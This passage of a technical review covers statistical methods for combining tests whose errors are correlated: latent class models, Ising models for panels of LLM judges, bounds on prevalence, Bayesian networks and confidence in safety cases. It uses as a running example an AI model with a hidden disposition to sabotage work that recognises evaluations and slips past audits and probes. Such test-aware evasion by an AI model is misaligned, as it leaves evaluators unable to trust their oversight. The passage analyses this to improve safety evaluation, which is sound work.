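where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the miss rates and $c_H$ is the covariance. The lower limit of zero reflects their decision to consider only positive dependence. Cases without the problem have a covariance of their own, so each dependent pair adds two unknowns. With three tests and one dependent pair, there are nine unknowns and only seven independent proportions. With four tests, the count leaves room for at most three dependent pairs out of six.

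Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, face this shortage in veterinary data and develop an iterative algorithm to limit the number of unknowns. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* adds that the covariances need constraints to keep every probability between 0 and 1, and that simple formulas for these constraints are rarely available for more than two tests.

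Random effects, which Qu, Tan and Kutner introduced for this purpose in 1996, instead explain why tests miss the same cases. Each case $k$ has an unobserved intensity $i_k$, such as how severe a patient's disease is or how openly a transcript shows deception. In the version that Dendukuri and Joseph use, test $j$ flags the case with probability

$$P(x_{jk}=1\mid d,\,i_k)=\Phi(a_{jd}+b_{jd}\,i_k),\qquad i_k\sim N(0,1)$$

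where $d$ is the true state, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $a$ sets the test's general tendency to flag, and $b$ sets how strongly it responds to intensity. If $b$ is zero for every test, the tests are conditionally independent. Suppose that $a$ = 1.19 and $b$ = 1 for both judges on deceptive transcripts. Each judge then catches 88% of transcripts with average intensity, 99% of those one standard deviation more obvious, and 58% of those one standard deviation less obvious. The average is 80%, and the covariance between the judges is about 0.047, close to the 0.05 in the example.

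This model can describe dependence among many tests with few unknowns, but only if one factor causes all of it. If each test has its own $a$ and $b$ in each class, four tests have 17 unknowns for 15 proportions, so the analyst has to set some of the unknowns equal to each other or to zero. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, name random effects and Albert and Dodd's finite mixtures as the basis of several later approaches. A finite mixture sorts cases into a few groups instead of placing them on a continuous scale. Choosing between random effects and a finite mixture means making an assumption about the dependence, and the test results may not be enough to check it.

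### Adding outside information

Informative priors allow these models to be used with fewer than four tests. Dendukuri and Joseph reanalyse the *Strongyloides* results from the refugees in Montreal, keeping the earlier priors on the tests' accuracy. To allow for shared errors, they also give each covariance a beta prior, rescaled to cover its possible range.

The two covariances raise the number of unknowns from five to seven, but the data still supply only three proportions, so the estimates depend more on the priors. Dendukuri and Joseph's rule of thumb is to use informative priors on at least as many unknowns as an analyst would otherwise have to fix, which is four here. If the analyst knows the covariance precisely, the method corrects for it. Otherwise, the intervals typically widen. For example, evaluators who considered any covariance from 0 to 0.10 plausible for the two judges would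 remain unsure whether a transcript that only the probe flags is more likely to be honest or deceptive.

Evaluators can also establish the truth for some of the cases. In the model for repeated judgements, Zhang and Martinez prove that a labelled subset reduces the ratings needed per item to two, even when the correlation between ratings is unknown. It also removes the need to assume that the judge is better than chance. But after accounting for the recorded characteristics in the model, which cases are labelled must not depend on their true state or their ratings. Labelling only the transcripts on which the judge's ratings disagree would violate this condition. If evaluators only need a rate for the whole population, they can instead use prediction-powered inference, which corrects the automated estimate using labels for a random sample of cases and makes no assumption about how the judge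 errs.

A small subset gives only a rough estimate of shared errors. If evaluators labelled 100 deceptive transcripts in the example, a 95% interval for the covariance between the judges' misses would run from about 0.01 to 0.09. Narrowing it to between 0.03 and 0.07 would take about 400 transcripts. Evaluators would also need to label honest transcripts to measure shared false alarms. If the human graders miss the same deception as the judges, their labels will hide the judges' shared errors, as labels can when evaluators validate a probe.

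### Ising models for panels of judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapt a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. For a panel of judges whose votes $x_j$ are 0 or 1, the probability of a pattern of votes when the true label is $y$ is

$$P(x\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}x_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}x_jx_k\Big)$$

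The field $h_j$ sets how readily judge $j$ votes 1. The coupling $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote 1 together, and negative if they tend not to. Setting every coupling to zero gives the ordinary latent class model. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=b_0+\sum_j\big(h_j^{(1)}-h_j^{(0)}\big)x_j+\sum_{j<k}\big(W_{jk}^{(1)}-W_{jk}^{(0)}\big)x_jx_k$$

where $b_0$ does not depend on the votes. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the last sum disappears. The best rule is then a weighted vote, but with different weights from the ones that independence would give. If the couplings differ between labels, agreement between a particular pair of judges is evidence in its own right.

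One of their examples has three judges, equally common labels and couplings that do not depend on the label. The first judge votes 0 and the other two vote 1. If we use the correct error rates for each judge but assume independence, the probability of label 1 is 96.8%. Including the couplings reduces it to 3.8%. The example is extreme because two of the judges vote for the wrong label more often than the right one.

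Their theorems show that adding judges does not necessarily fix the problem. In the first, each judge votes 1 half the time whatever the true label, so no judge is informative alone. But the judges mostly vote the same way for one label and split for the other. A rule that assumes independence ignores the votes, while a rule that uses how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

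The second theorem covers judges who are better than chance. Suppose half the items are positive. On 70% of the positive items, 93% of a large panel vote correctly. On the other 30%, only 7% do, because most of the judges fail together. On negative items, about a third of the panel always votes positive. Each judge is then right about two-thirds of the time on either label. A rule that assumes the judges err independently misclassifies the second group however many judges it uses, so it gets 15% of all items wrong. The best rule labels an item positive when the panel is nearly unanimous either way. In a safety evaluation, a panel that almost unanimously finds nothing wrong could then be more worrying than one with scattered false alarms. This depends on harmless cases reliably producing some flags, and the theorem doesn't show how common such panels are.

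They tested their models with six language-model judges on three tasks:

- **Relevance:** whether a passage answers a question, with about 3,000 items from WikiQA.
- **Toxicity:** whether at least half of the human annotators called a comment toxic, with 4,000 comments spread evenly over four levels of agreement.
- **Summarisation:** whether a news summary is factually correct, with 1,100 items, about half of them containing synthetic errors.

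They fitted the models without labels, using expectation-maximisation with a pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the probability of a whole pattern with the product of each judge's probability given the other votes. Averaged over 20 trials, the accuracies were:

| Task | Couplings differ by label | Same couplings for both labels | Weighted vote | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
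| Toxicity | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Summarisation | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

The most flexible model beat the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points on every task. With six judges, it has 43 unknowns to estimate from 63 independent proportions, but with fewer than five judges the unknowns would outnumber the proportions. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned any hyperparameters (settings that the fitting procedure does not estimate) by hand for best performance, which may have favoured the models with more settings. They also scored the final labels rather than the judges' estimated error rates, which an analyst needs to say how strong a clean result is. Their theorems assume that the analyst already knows the fields and couplings, and the paper leaves the proof that the fitting procedure finds them to later work.

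### Bounds under any dependence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, allow the errors of several language models to be related in any way. Without further information, the prevalence $\theta$ could then be any value from 0 to 1, because for every $\theta$ the data are consistent with responses that have the same distribution for positive and negative items, and so are unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positive items get at least as many positive responses as negative items do does not narrow this range, because the two distributions could still be equal.

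A larger sample doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that if a method always returns an interval, and the interval contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time however the tests' errors depend on each other, the method must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

Useful bounds require some knowledge of accuracy. Suppose validation data show that a test has a sensitivity of at least $a$ and a specificity of at least $b$, and the test flags a share $w$ of all items. Since it flags at least a share $a$ of the positive items, $w$ is at least $a\theta$. It also flags at most all of the positive items and a share $1-b$ of the negative ones. Together these give

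$$\frac{w+b-1}{b}\le\theta\le\frac{w}{a}$$

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example with two judges and a probe, each test flags half of the transcripts. If evaluators know only that each has a sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%, the prevalence is between 37.5% and 62.5%, however many errors the judges share.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had classified as toxic or not. Experts had found 65% of them toxic.

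| Information used | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| All three models, each identified | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| All three, allowing for sampling error in their error rates | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| Only how many of the three flagged each response | 34.8% to 73.1% |

Adding the two weaker models to GPT-4 did not narrow the bounds. Using only vote counts made the bounds nearly twice as wide, because a count hides which models flagged a response. A larger set of 28,194 responses had only vote counts, which gave bounds of 55.4% to 100%.

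These bounds are wide partly because the method uses the sensitivity and specificity only as minimum values. If the evaluator knew that GPT-4's sensitivity was exactly 79.5% and its specificity exactly 87.1%, its flag rate of 56.2% would fix the prevalence at 65%, with no assumption about the other models. But error rates measured on one set of items may not hold on another.

A graded result, such as how many of five prompts produce a positive response, can also narrow the bounds. In a simulation with a true prevalence of 65%, using the full distribution of these counts instead of only their average narrowed the bounds from 38.3%–81.2% to 47.9%–78.4%.

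Chen and colleagues also let the analyst validate a joint result directly, for example by measuring how often an item is actually negative when a trusted subset of models agrees that it is negative. They use this rate to bound the prevalence. Evaluators could use the same measurement to assess an individual transcript that both judges passed, because the measured rate already accounts for the judges' shared misses.

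### Checking a fitted model

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with a model that assumes independence and checking for residual correlations. The residual for each pair of tests is the observed correlation minus the correlation predicted by the fitted model. A large residual suggests shared errors. With three tests, as in the example, the independence model fits exactly, so the residuals are zero even though the judges share errors.

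With four tests, we can check the assumption that their errors are independent. If it holds, multiplying the covariance of one pair by the covariance of the other pair gives the same product for all three ways of dividing the tests into pairs. For two judges and two probes, the product is 0.0126 when the judges form one pair and the probes the other, and 0.0081 for both mixed pairings. This difference shows that some tests share errors, but not whether the judges or the probes do.

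Another check compares the probability each model gives to cases left out of the fitting. This can expose a model with too many unknowns, which fits the original cases well but new ones badly. But the two accounts of the four tests assign the same probability to every pattern, so they score equally on any number of new cases, even though the judges' $J$ is 0.6 in one and 0.75 in the other. Balasubramanian and colleagues also recommend refitting from different random starting points to see whether the estimates are stable, and checking the predicted probabilities against a small labelled set.

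With labelled data, the analyst can check independence directly by measuring correlations between test results among the positive cases and among the negative ones. In the hearing data, this check decisively rejected independence. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring these correlations both between different models and between repeated prompts to the same model, and recalculating the bounds leaving out each model in turn. Leaving out GPT-4 widened the bounds on toxicity to between 39.1% and 73.0%. If no prevalence is consistent with both the assumed error rates and the new results, either the error rates no longer apply or the mismatch is due to sampling error.

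Without labels, evaluators have to rely on their knowledge of how the tests work. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using this knowledge to specify in advance which tests may be dependent. For example, if both judges run on the same language model with similar instructions, but the two probes were trained on different data with different labels, evaluators have a reason to include a covariance between the judges and model the probes as independent.

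## Bayesian networks

Dividing the bad models into those that recognise tests and those that do not was enough to show that the audit and the probe tend to miss the same ones. With a dozen tests and several shared causes, there would be too many such divisions to track by hand. A Bayesian network records which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others, and software can use it to update all their probabilities when a new finding arrives.

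Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, give the usual definition. Each node of the network is a variable with a finite number of states. Arrows run from parent nodes to child nodes and never form a loop. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of any complete set of states is then the product of one entry from each table:

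$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(X_j\mid \text{pa}(X_j))$$

Here $\text{pa}(X_j)$ stands for the parents of $X_j$, and a variable without parents has an unconditional probability. The missing arrows represent the assumption that, once we know the states of a variable's parents, only its descendants can provide more information about it.

### The running example as a network

The network for the running example has four nodes. $H$ is the hidden disposition to sabotage work, $R$ is "the model recognises the test", and the other two are the results of the audit and the probe. Arrows run from $H$ and from $R$ to each result. A quarter of bad models recognise the test. Suppose that a quarter of harmless models do too, so that no arrow is needed between $H$ and $R$, and that harmless models behave the same whether or not they recognise it. The tables for the two results are:

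| Probability of a clean result | Model recognises the test | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, if $H$ is true | 90% | 10% |
| Probe, if $H$ is true | 50% | 10% |
| Audit, if $H$ is false | 95% | 95% |
| Probe, if $H$ is false | 90% | 90% |

The rows for bad models use the same miss rates as before, so the audit still misses 30% of bad models overall and the probe misses 20%.

To find the probability of $H$ after two clean results, multiply the four table entries for each combination of $H$ and $R$:

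| $H$ | $R$ | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.01125 |
| True | No | 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| False | Yes | 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.19238 |
| False | No | 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.57713 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.7815, which is the chance that both results are clean. The two rows in which $H$ is true add up to 0.012. The probability of $H$ given two clean results is therefore 0.012/0.7815 = 1.54%, twice the 0.77% that independent tests would give.

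The two results depend on each other because they have $R$ as a common parent. Of the bad models that pass the audit, 75% recognise the test, so the probe misses 40% of them, compared with 20% of all bad models. If evaluators already know that a bad model recognises the test, its audit result gives them no further information about $R$. The probe misses 50% of such models whether or not they pass the audit, so observing $R$ removes the dependence.

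Knowing $R$ also makes a large difference to the conclusion. After two clean results, the probability of $H$ is 5.5% if the model recognises the test and 0.13% if it does not.

Evaluators will rarely know $R$ for certain, but they can add an imperfect detector of test awareness as a child of $R$. Suppose it flags 80% of the models that recognise the test and 10% of those that don't. On its own, the detector is no evidence about $H$, because bad and harmless models recognise tests equally often. After two clean results, however, a flag from the detector raises the probability of $H$ from 1.54% to 4.1%, and no flag lowers it to 0.52%. (Real detectors are probably weaker than this, judging by the ones that Donnelly and colleagues tested.)

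Two arrows that meet at the same node have the opposite effect. $H$ and $R$ are independent at first, but they become dependent once evaluators see the audit result, which is a child of both. A clean audit alone lowers the probability of $H$ from 10% to 3.4%. If evaluators then learn that the model recognised the test, the probability rises to 9.5%, because recognition would explain the clean result even if the model were bad.

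The network needs only slightly fewer numbers in this example. The joint distribution of four yes-or-no variables has 15 free probabilities, and the network needs 10. With twelve tests instead of two, the joint distribution would have 16,383 and the network would need 50.

### Testing software against a faulty specification

In their 2025 report on quantifying confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use a small network to study a shared cause of error in software testing. Engineers use the same specification to build the system and to derive the test oracle, which is the reference used to judge whether each output is right. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause errors in both the system and the test. In an AI evaluation, a judge model that scores transcripts serves as the oracle, and the description of bad behaviour in the judge's instructions is part of the specification.

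The specification is the parent of both the system and the oracle, and these two are the parents of the test result. The specification is correct with probability 99%. The system is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is not. Another node records whether assessors have high confidence that the specification is testable, which they do for 95% of correct specifications and 20% of incorrect ones. The probability of a correct oracle depends on both:

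| Probability of a correct oracle | High confidence in testability | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 99% | 70% |
| Incorrect specification | 2% | 1% |

The last table gives the probability that the system passes its tests:

| Probability of passing | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby entered the network into Hugin, a program for such calculations, and report these results:

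| | Testability not assessed | High confidence in testability |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| System is correct, given that it passed | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| System is correct, given that it failed | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Without an assessment of testability, a pass favours a correct system by only 3 to 1. The 99.49% in the third row is high mainly because the system had a 98.5% probability of being correct before testing. When assessors have high confidence in testability, the ratio rises to 7.5 to 1 without any extra tests, because a testable specification makes a bad oracle less likely.

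However, the printed tables give 13.7% and 7.6% for the first row, not the reported 33.07% and 13.33%. Both reported figures follow if an incorrect system passes a bad oracle about 86% of the time instead of 30%. Assessing testability helps with either number, so the qualitative lesson still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked" their inputs "from the air" and that nobody should consider them realistic. They think that the relationships matter more than the values, and that filling in the tables makes assessors think seriously about how the claims depend on each other.

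### When a favourable second argument lowers confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their network partly from *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, in which Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked how much a second line of argument adds to a first. Their example is a safety system that must act when called on, and the claim is that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. One line of argument is a long run of tests without a failure, and the other is verification, a proof that the system meets its specification.

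The specification is a parent of the system's failure rate, the oracle and the verification result. The failure rate affects the tests and the verification, and the oracle affects the tests. Littlewood and Wright make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that verification against a wrong specification always succeeds. With a correct oracle, a system that fails on a fraction $s$ of demands passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-s)^n$. The formula they derive for the remaining doubt has 12 adjustable parameters besides the claimed failure rate.

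In the example they present as reasonably plausible, either line alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. This good result depends on an unusual assumption. They give the covariance between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle as 0.075, but the probabilities they print make it −0.075. The specification is wrong 35% of the time and the oracle 50% of the time, yet both are wrong only 10% of the time, whereas independence would imply 17.5%. Applying their formula with the same separate error rates but different amounts of overlap gives:

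| Specification and oracle both wrong | Doubt after verification | Doubt after testing | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (their example) | 12.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (independent) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |

If the dependence is positive, which Littlewood and Wright consider more likely, the second line of evidence removes only about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two-thirds.

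They also found cases in which good news lowers confidence. In one, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert expected a system built to a correct specification to fail about once in 2,500 demands. That failure rate is well within the claim, but it should have produced about seven failures in that many tests. The absence of failures therefore raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. Confidence in the claim falls because the expert also believes that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a bad system.

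The more surprising case has two lines of argument, each of which raises confidence on its own:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding the successful verification to the test results raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert in this example is 99.97% sure that the specification is correct, but expects only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification to be perfect. Verification against a correct specification almost never succeeds for an imperfect system, so it succeeds in less than 1% of cases. Verification against a wrong specification always succeeds, which makes a success about 118 times more probable if the specification is wrong. A wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which would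 have let a bad system pass all 10,006 tests.

The effect requires a hidden fault that makes both results come out well and also makes the system likely to be bad. Given the first result, the second must also be more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. The running example meets these conditions if the audit misses only 1% of the bad models that don't recognise the test, the probe returns a clean result for 99% of the bad models that do, and the other numbers stay the same. A clean probe result alone still favours safety by 2.8 to 1. After a clean audit, though, nearly all the remaining bad models recognise the test, and those models pass the probe more often than harmless models do. A clean probe result then raises the probability of $H$ slightly, from 2.6% to 2.8%.

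Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems, and they concede that some of the parameters in their example look unlikely. They could not find a case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. They warn that if they had fed one set of numbers into a program instead of deriving a formula, the program would have returned a single plausible figure, and nobody would have noticed that the verification had lowered it.

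### Drawn by hand or generated from an argument

Building a network takes skilled work, and a safety team may already have an assurance case that diagrams its claims and evidence. Several researchers have therefore tried to generate the network from the diagram. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an automated method in 2011. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, each claim in the argument becomes a variable with an arrow to the claim it supports, so the network has the same shape as the argument.

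They object that this leaves out the main reason for using a network. An argument diagram shows which claims support which conclusion, but not whether two supporting claims could fail for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator argues that a model has no hidden disposition because the audit and the probe were both clean. Converting this diagram would produce a network with the two results and the conclusion, but no node $R$ for whether the model recognises the test, unless someone thought to add it. If the evaluator then used the separate miss rates, the probability of $H$ would be 0.77% instead of 1.54%.

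Nešić and colleagues also generate networks, but their concern is a different fault in earlier methods. The probability of a conclusion $q$ with premises $p_1,\dots,p_n$ includes the cases in which some premises are false. Experts find it hard to say how probable the conclusion would be in those cases, and generous guesses can leave the conclusion with a high probability even when a crucial premise is false. Nešić and colleagues avoid the guesses by calculating only a lower limit. Counting just the cases in which every premise is true gives

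$$P(q)\ \ge\ P(q\mid p_1,\dots,p_n)\,P(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

Their method starts from a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used format for assurance cases, and first checks that the diagram is well formed. They report that the method gives sensible results on the modified examples that other researchers had used to criticise earlier methods.

The lower limit still contains $P(p_1,\dots,p_n)$, the probability that all the premises are true together. If there are two premises and each is 90% probable, this can be anything from 80% to 90%, depending on how often they fail together. The diagram does not supply that information. (Rules for propagating confidence through an argument have to deal with the same gap.)

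Littlewood and Wright's work suggests that networks for two separate lines of argument are hard to combine automatically. They could remove one line of argument from their network and obtain a sensible network for the other. But they found no standard operation for joining two finished networks, because the links between the two lines are additional beliefs that neither network contains. Someone drawing a network by hand can include these links, but will still omit any shared cause they fail to consider.

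### Networks for AI risk and AI consciousness

Few Bayesian networks have been published in AI so far. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends them for setting limits on acceptable risk and calls their use in AI risk management "underexplored". The most detailed recent example is in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

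For each kind of attack, they estimate the yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The root of the network is an AI system's benchmark score, recorded as the hardest task the system can complete. The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Arrows run from the scores to the four factors and to the separate steps of the attack, such as gaining access or moving through the victim's network.

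An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the probability of each step $s_i$ given success at the previous step and the benchmark score $B$:

$$P(\text{success}\mid B)=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{i-1},B)$$

This accounts for some of the dependence between steps, since an attacker who has managed one step is probably more able to manage the next. It accounts for all of the dependence if completing a step guarantees that every earlier step has succeeded, but Murray and colleagues say that the order of the factors need not match the order of the attack. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and complete each of three steps 90% of the time, while the others complete each step 10% of the time. All three steps then succeed in 36.5% of attacks. Treating the steps as independent gives 12.5%, and conditioning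 each step only on the one before gives 33.6%. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their network can't give the probability of one step given success at an arbitrary other step.

The numbers come from nine cybersecurity specialists, of 43 approached, who each supplied about 50 estimates for a single kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a stated confidence in that range. The specialists discussed their answers and then estimated again. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure however capable the AI was.

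Collecting thousands of estimates this way for all nine attacks would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on Claude's.

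To calculate the total risk, Murray and colleagues repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges, taking every value in a draw from the same expert. The expert acts as another common parent, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts within a draw would let high and low values cancel and make the total look more certain than it is. In seven of the nine models, current AI raises the expected damage, but they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

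All the evidence about the AI in this network is behavioural and enters at the top. The network uses benchmark scores to predict harm, and does not use later findings to revise beliefs about what a model is like. In the running example, by contrast, the test results are children of the claim $H$, and the calculation runs backwards from the results to $H$.

The Digital Consciousness Model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, does run backwards in this way, and includes findings about both internals and behaviour. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 indicators, such as whether a system has internal representations of itself and how well it solves visual puzzles. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, often through intermediate subfeatures, and the features are evidence for consciousness. Each of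 13 views of consciousness has its own network, because the views disagree about which features matter. The overall result is an average across the views, weighted by how plausible experts find each one.

The layer of features prevents related indicators from counting as independent evidence, because indicators of the same feature have that feature as a common parent. If the conditional probability tables are fixed, no number of indicators confirming a feature can favour consciousness more strongly than certainty that the feature is present would. An AI evaluator could use the same structure for several probes that all respond to one internal representation.

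Shiller and colleagues describe the strength of evidence in words and convert the words into numbers. "Strong support" has a base value of 8 to 1, and a second rating indicates how rare the feature is in non-conscious systems. If half of those systems have the feature, the procedure gives it a probability of 89% in conscious systems. Finding the feature then favours consciousness by only 1.8 to 1, while its absence counts against consciousness by 4.5 to 1. If a feature has the same "strong support" but is rated strongly demanding, meaning that about 11% of non-conscious systems have it, finding it favours consciousness by 6.75 to 1. A reader who sees only the "strong support" rating could therefore badly misjudge how much a finding counts.

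The model gives every system a prior probability of one in six. The evidence then counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and strongly favours it in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the probabilities and trust the direction of the evidence and the ranking of systems more. The evidence about internals comes mostly from experts' survey answers about whether a system has a property, not from measurements of its activations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes another layered Bayesian model for the same question, with indicators grouped by the level at which a system's functioning is described.

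None of these networks combines internal and behavioural findings into a judgement that an AI model is safe. Evaluators could draw such a network for hidden sabotage, based on the running example. To fill in its probability tables, they would have to measure how often an audit and a probe each miss bad models, both when the models recognise a test and when they do not.

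## Confidence in safety arguments

Engineers who write assurance cases usually start with an argument in words rather than a Bayesian network, and ask how far they can rely on each step. Some then put numbers on the steps and combine them, which again requires judging whether the steps could fail together.

### Two arguments instead of one

Suppose a developer's safety case claims that a model has no hidden disposition to sabotage work because a probe detected none. A sceptical reader will ask which version of the model the probe read, how researchers validated the probe, and whether it works on models that can detect that they are being tested. If the developer answers every such question inside the safety case, the main line of reasoning becomes hard to find. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes writing a safety argument, which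 explains why the system is safe, and a separate confidence argument, which explains why readers can rely on the inferences and evidence in the safety argument.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, describe how the two connect. The writers mark "assurance claim points" on the diagram of the safety argument, each attached to an inference, an item of evidence or a piece of context such as a definition. At each point they argue that credible support exists, that they have identified the gaps in that support, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. For the probe, this might look as follows:

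| Point in the safety argument | What the confidence argument has to support | A gap that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the probe came back clean | The probe read the model that the developer will release, with the threshold used in validation | The developer made small changes to the model after the test |
| Context: what counts as the disposition | The transcripts cover circumstances in which the disposition would show | Nobody knows which circumstances would trigger it |
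| Inference: the disposition is absent | The probe would probably have flagged a model with the disposition | The miss rate comes from planted dispositions |

The developer can largely settle the evidence row by checking records, but the inference row is harder. Even if the 20% miss rate in the running example is right, a clean probe result alone lowers the probability of the disposition only from 10% to 2.4%, and the developer has to argue that 2.4% is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues' approach is qualitative and doesn't supply a threshold. In very large safety cases, a confidence argument for every point may be impractical, so the developer has to start with the points that pose the most risk.

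*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes a further argument about how people operate the system, linked in a similar way to the design-time argument. In an AI safety case, this further argument could include findings from monitored use.

### Specific reasons for doubt

Goodenough and colleagues call the gaps defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument. Most arguments in a safety case have the form "if $E$, then usually $C$, unless $R$, $S$ or $T$", and the list of exceptions is never complete. Goodenough and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which Harry is said to be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

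| Defeater | Target | Harry's citizenship | The clean probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The conclusion | Harry renounced his citizenship | The model sabotaged a task in internal use and hid it |
| Undercutting | The inference | Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda | The model recognised the test, and the probe often misses such models |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The probe read an earlier version of the model |

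An undercutting defeater weakens the argument for a conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Harry could have become a citizen later, and a model that recognises a test may be harmless. In the running example, a clean probe result has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to 1 in favour of safety on average, but only 1.8 to 1 if the model recognised the test.

The people who build a safety case are badly placed to find its defeaters. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest that the team first attacks its own case, then gives it to colleagues who did not build it, and finally to outsiders, revising the argument after each round. They compare this process to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution each argue for one side and their biases partly cancel. They cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch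 in a missile defence system. One person involved attributed the finding partly to the fact that the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, likewise expects improving the process to help more than inventing new notations, and wants developers to look for ways the system may be unsafe. But opposing biases between developers and reviewers can't help with a defeater that neither side thinks of. If both learned about deception from the same few model organisms, they may overlook the same kinds of deception.

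### Counting the defeaters that remain

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and eliminate them. Goodenough and colleagues take this idea from Francis Bacon and a way of scoring confidence from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. If engineers have identified $n$ defeaters and eliminated $i$ of them, the "Baconian probability" of the claim is $i/n$.

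The worked example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. One test runs three of the blocks successfully.

| Defeaters | Identified | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: one of the four blocks contains such an error | 4 | 3 |
| Undercutting: successful runs of every block would not establish the claim | 1 | 1 |
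| Undermining: the verdict on the test is wrong, the results belong to another version, or the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

The engineers eliminate the undercutting defeater by proof, because the claim follows from the definition of the error once every block has run successfully. The score is 4/8. They must not simplify it to 1/2, because 4/8 means four reasons for doubt remain and 1/2 means only one does. A score of 0/8 would mean the engineers had eliminated none of the eight reasons for doubt, but the claim could still be true.

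An ordinary probability, by contrast, would start high and rise only slightly. If one block in 1,000 contains such an error, the claim is 99.6% probable before the test and 99.9% afterwards. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it shows why the test should raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures for a similar reason.

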